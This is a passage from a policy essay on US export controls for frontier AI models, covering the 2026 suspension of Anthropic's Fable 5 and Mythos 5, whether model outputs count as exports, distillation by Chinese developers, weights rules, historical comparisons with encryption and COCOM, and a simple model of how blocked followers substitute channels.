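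### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government tried to control access to AI models directly. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person in any country, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to separate its users by nationality, so it had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

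The dispute was about hacking, not distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

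The government soon began to ease the controls. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes a second letter, dated 26 June, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July.

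For almost three weeks, no follower could openly buy Fable's outputs. Moonshot allegedly used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose release *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) dates to 16 July, only 15 days after Fable returned. Moonshot could have collected some data in those 15 days or in the few days before the suspension, but the timetable makes it even harder to believe that Fable contributed much to K3.

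The order was both too broad and too narrow as a way to stop diffusion. It cut off Americans along with everyone else, but left Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models on sale. A narrower order that spared Americans would have been hard to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that opening an account takes little more than an email address and a form with no question about nationality. Users can hide their location with a VPN, and an American can forward answers to anyone.

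In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Loveless gives the case for the order. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology as well as goods. If officials believed that foreigners might obtain dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This argument is reasonable in an emergency, but a permanent control on outputs would need a way to tell customers apart.

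### Whether an answer is an export

It is also uncertain whether the government had the power to issue the order. Commerce relied on both a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about military and intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, whatever they wanted the models for.

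When someone abroad sends Claude a question, they get an answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as releasing the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the provider didn't hand over the technology or source code.

The government's best reply may be that selling a model's answers resembles releasing the technology if a customer can use enough of them to reproduce part of the model, a process called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By analogy, the possibility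 of reconstructing a model would not make every answer an export.

Another theory is that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But such a control would cover only dangerous answers, and the most useful ones for distillation may be ordinary solutions to coding or mathematics problems.

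A company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada sued over the order. The government has since lifted it, so the courts may never decide the main question.

### Singapore subsidiaries, sanctions and new bills

Without a rule on model access, each American developer decides which Chinese companies to serve. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But that list restricts what the Pentagon buys, and selling model access to the subsidiaries was legal.

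The law is stricter for chips than for access to models. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes a 2023 rule that requires a licence for chip sales to companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they operate. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary might therefore need a licence to buy Nvidia chips, but not to use a model running on thousands of them in America.

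The three leading sellers restrict access differently, so a follower that one company refuses can try the others. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong, but its terms ban distillation. OpenAI excludes mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and it suspended API customers linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic restricts access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

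The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware industry. When one country tightened its rules, spyware companies set up subsidiaries in another. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers once export controls restricted it. The think tank wants sellers to find out who ultimately owns their customers and resellers, and officials to track people who move from a restricted company to a new one. These checks would make it harder to use an openly owned subsidiary, but they would do less against the thousands of false accounts that Anthropic describes, whose holders lie about who they are.

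Sanctions are another option. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and said sanctions might follow. They would punish a company after it had distilled a model and might deter others, but they could not remove what the company's model had already learned. The sanctions law also has an exception for "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Sanctions on a developer like Moonshot could cause trouble for American companies that build on its weights, as Cursor does.

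Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of items that export law covers, which would strengthen the legal basis for the November chip rule. To control model outputs, the bureau would still have to write a rule specifying which models and customers it covered.

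Senators have proposed bills to track chips, let Congress review export licences for China, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The bills all concern hardware, where controls already work best.

### The rule on closed weights

The only US rule specifically about model weights has been the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 34 times the compute of Kimi K2.5's main training run, by the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, so the rule applied only to models at or near the frontier.

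The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published ones, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Stopping a company from sending a model to Germany would have achieved little if anyone there could download a better one. On this principle, the control would have covered fewer models as followers published stronger ones.

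Frontier developers rarely sell their weights, so the licence requirement would have stopped few sales. Its main purpose was to make American companies keep copies abroad only in secure data centres. That might have made theft harder, although thieves would have ignored the requirement itself.

The rule was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, challenged how the department had done this. The law firm Pillsbury advised at the time that the rule was still legally in force, which left companies to decide how much risk to take. The bureau formally repealed it only in November 2026, along with the specific control on weights.

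Supporters of a new weights control can argue that weights are a better target than API access. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and whoever has them can run the model. A control on weights also wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who use the model while its weights stay on the developer's servers, but for the same reason it wouldn't affect distillation.

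### Published methods and foreign colleagues

Export law generally exempts technology and software that anyone can obtain. Once DeepSeek had published GRPO, an American company could discuss the method with a Chinese one without a licence. The same exemption covers published weights. A government would have to impose controls on methods or weights before they were published, and in the United States it would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

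American law also has little power over what Chinese developers publish. Even if Meta and Google stopped releasing weights, followers could still download Qwen and Kimi. An American ban on publishing might therefore weaken American open-weight developers without depriving followers of much.

Export controls can cover unpublished knowledge through the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in America on a temporary visa, the law treats it as an export to China. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents, so a Chinese-born colleague with a green card can see the same technology without a licence.

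The rule helps only if the knowledge is controlled. Now that the specific control on model weights is gone, most methods for training a language model probably fall outside the rule, unless the government covers them with an individual order, as it did for Fable. Companies can use confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law instead, but neither stops a researcher from taking general skill and judgment to a new job.

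A strict rule could also slow American developers, which rely heavily on foreign researchers. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models, which risked excluding people who could have fixed the flaw that worried the government. Rozenshtein warns that such controls would make it much harder to attract foreign researchers over the long term. Some of them might join lagging developers instead.

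### Comparisons with encryption and the Cold War

People who doubt that governments can control AI often compare it with encryption. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions. But programmers elsewhere could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics. The encryption program PGP spread across the internet after its release in 1991, and in 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad. The government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000.

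Published weights are like the encryption program PGP in that a copy costs almost nothing and no government can recall it. The comparison works less well for the rest of AI. An ordinary home computer could run PGP, while Kimi K3 needs expensive data-centre hardware. A competent programmer could also rebuild an encryption program from a textbook, but a developer that reads the R1 paper still needs a good base model and a lot of compute.

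Abiri (2025) similarly argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads are short-lived because AI is software that spreads quickly. He cites the gap in benchmark scores between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so this fall exaggerates how far the Chinese systems caught up. His argument is also about whether countries should give up safety rules to stay ahead, and a seven-month lead could still be useful to defenders even if it is too short to justify giving up those rules.

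COCOM is a more encouraging precedent for chip controls. From around 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used this committee to agree on which goods to withhold from communist countries. It dealt mostly with physical products that few countries could make, and no member could make an exception without the others' agreement. Chipmaking equipment fits this model well, because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make much of the most advanced machinery.

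Even so, COCOM failed in the early 1980s to stop companies in Japan and Norway from supplying the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers for making submarine propellers. A control also has little effect if an ally's company can lawfully make the sale instead, as Japanese and Dutch companies did when they sold chipmaking equipment to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM, gives members no veto over each other's exports.

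China also buys far more from the United States and its allies than the Soviet Union ever did, so a strict policy costs those countries more in lost trade. COCOM's members could take a long time to agree on a list of restricted goods because military hardware changed slowly. Taking that long would be a serious problem with AI models, which followers match in about seven months.

### Costs for other countries

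The AI Diffusion Rule would have put more than 100 countries into tiers with different access to chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the European Commission thought the rule would damage American relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule sent 120 countries the message that they could not count on American suppliers. Chipmakers warned that some of these customers would turn to China.

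The November rule affects fewer countries but has already caused disruption. *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites media reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Singapore's government could not confirm this, and the halt may be temporary while data centres find out how to get licences. The credit-rating agency Fitch expects data-centre investment across Asia-Pacific to slow. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them.

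American officials answer that they want the world to use American technology. In CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department says the rule is meant to protect sensitive technology while promoting its use for legitimate business. Trump said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing".

For countries without a frontier developer, the June order was probably more alarming than the chip rules. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable and Mythos without warning, through no fault of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski, two British academics, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that the United States has now shown it can withdraw that access within days. Because most countries can't afford to train a rival model, the two recommend negotiating guarantees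 of access and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

Many of the best open models are Chinese. If controls that protect American models from distillation also lead foreign governments and companies to rely on Qwen or Kimi, they will give Chinese developers more customers and perhaps more income.

### When a blocked follower finds another route

A follower that loses one channel will try to replace it. It might buy outputs from another developer or through a reseller, distil the best published model on its own chips, or hire people who know how to do without the outputs. Gan's model of a follower that both researches and copies shows how much such substitution could matter.

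In the original example, the lag in months is 0.8 (the leader's 1 unit of monthly progress minus 0.2 from the follower's own research) divided by the copying rate. Now suppose that outputs from the leader's models account for 0.04 of the copying rate of 0.10, and the government blocks them:

| What happens to the outputs | Copying rate | Steady lag | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
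| Nothing | 0.10 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Blocked, but half the flow finds another route | 0.08 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Blocked completely | 0.06 | 13 months | 27 months |

If half the flow reaches the follower by another route, the control adds two months to the lag instead of five. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either the 0.04 or the share that a real follower could replace. The lag would also grow slowly, by less than two weeks in the first three months of the control in the middle case.

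Controls on one channel can also increase the use of another. A shortage of chips reportedly led some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude, for example. The November rule could therefore make the outputs of American models more valuable to followers just as developers are trying to protect them. But a follower that has lost its chips can do less with the outputs it collects, so the two controls may work better together than separately.

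Lost sales can also reduce the benefit of a control, because frontier developers use income from customers, including foreign ones, to pay for research. In the middle case, the control widens the steady capability gap from 8 units to 10 if the leader's pace doesn't change. If the control also slowed the leader by 10%, the gap would be 8.75 units, and if it slowed the leader by 16%, the gap would return to 8.
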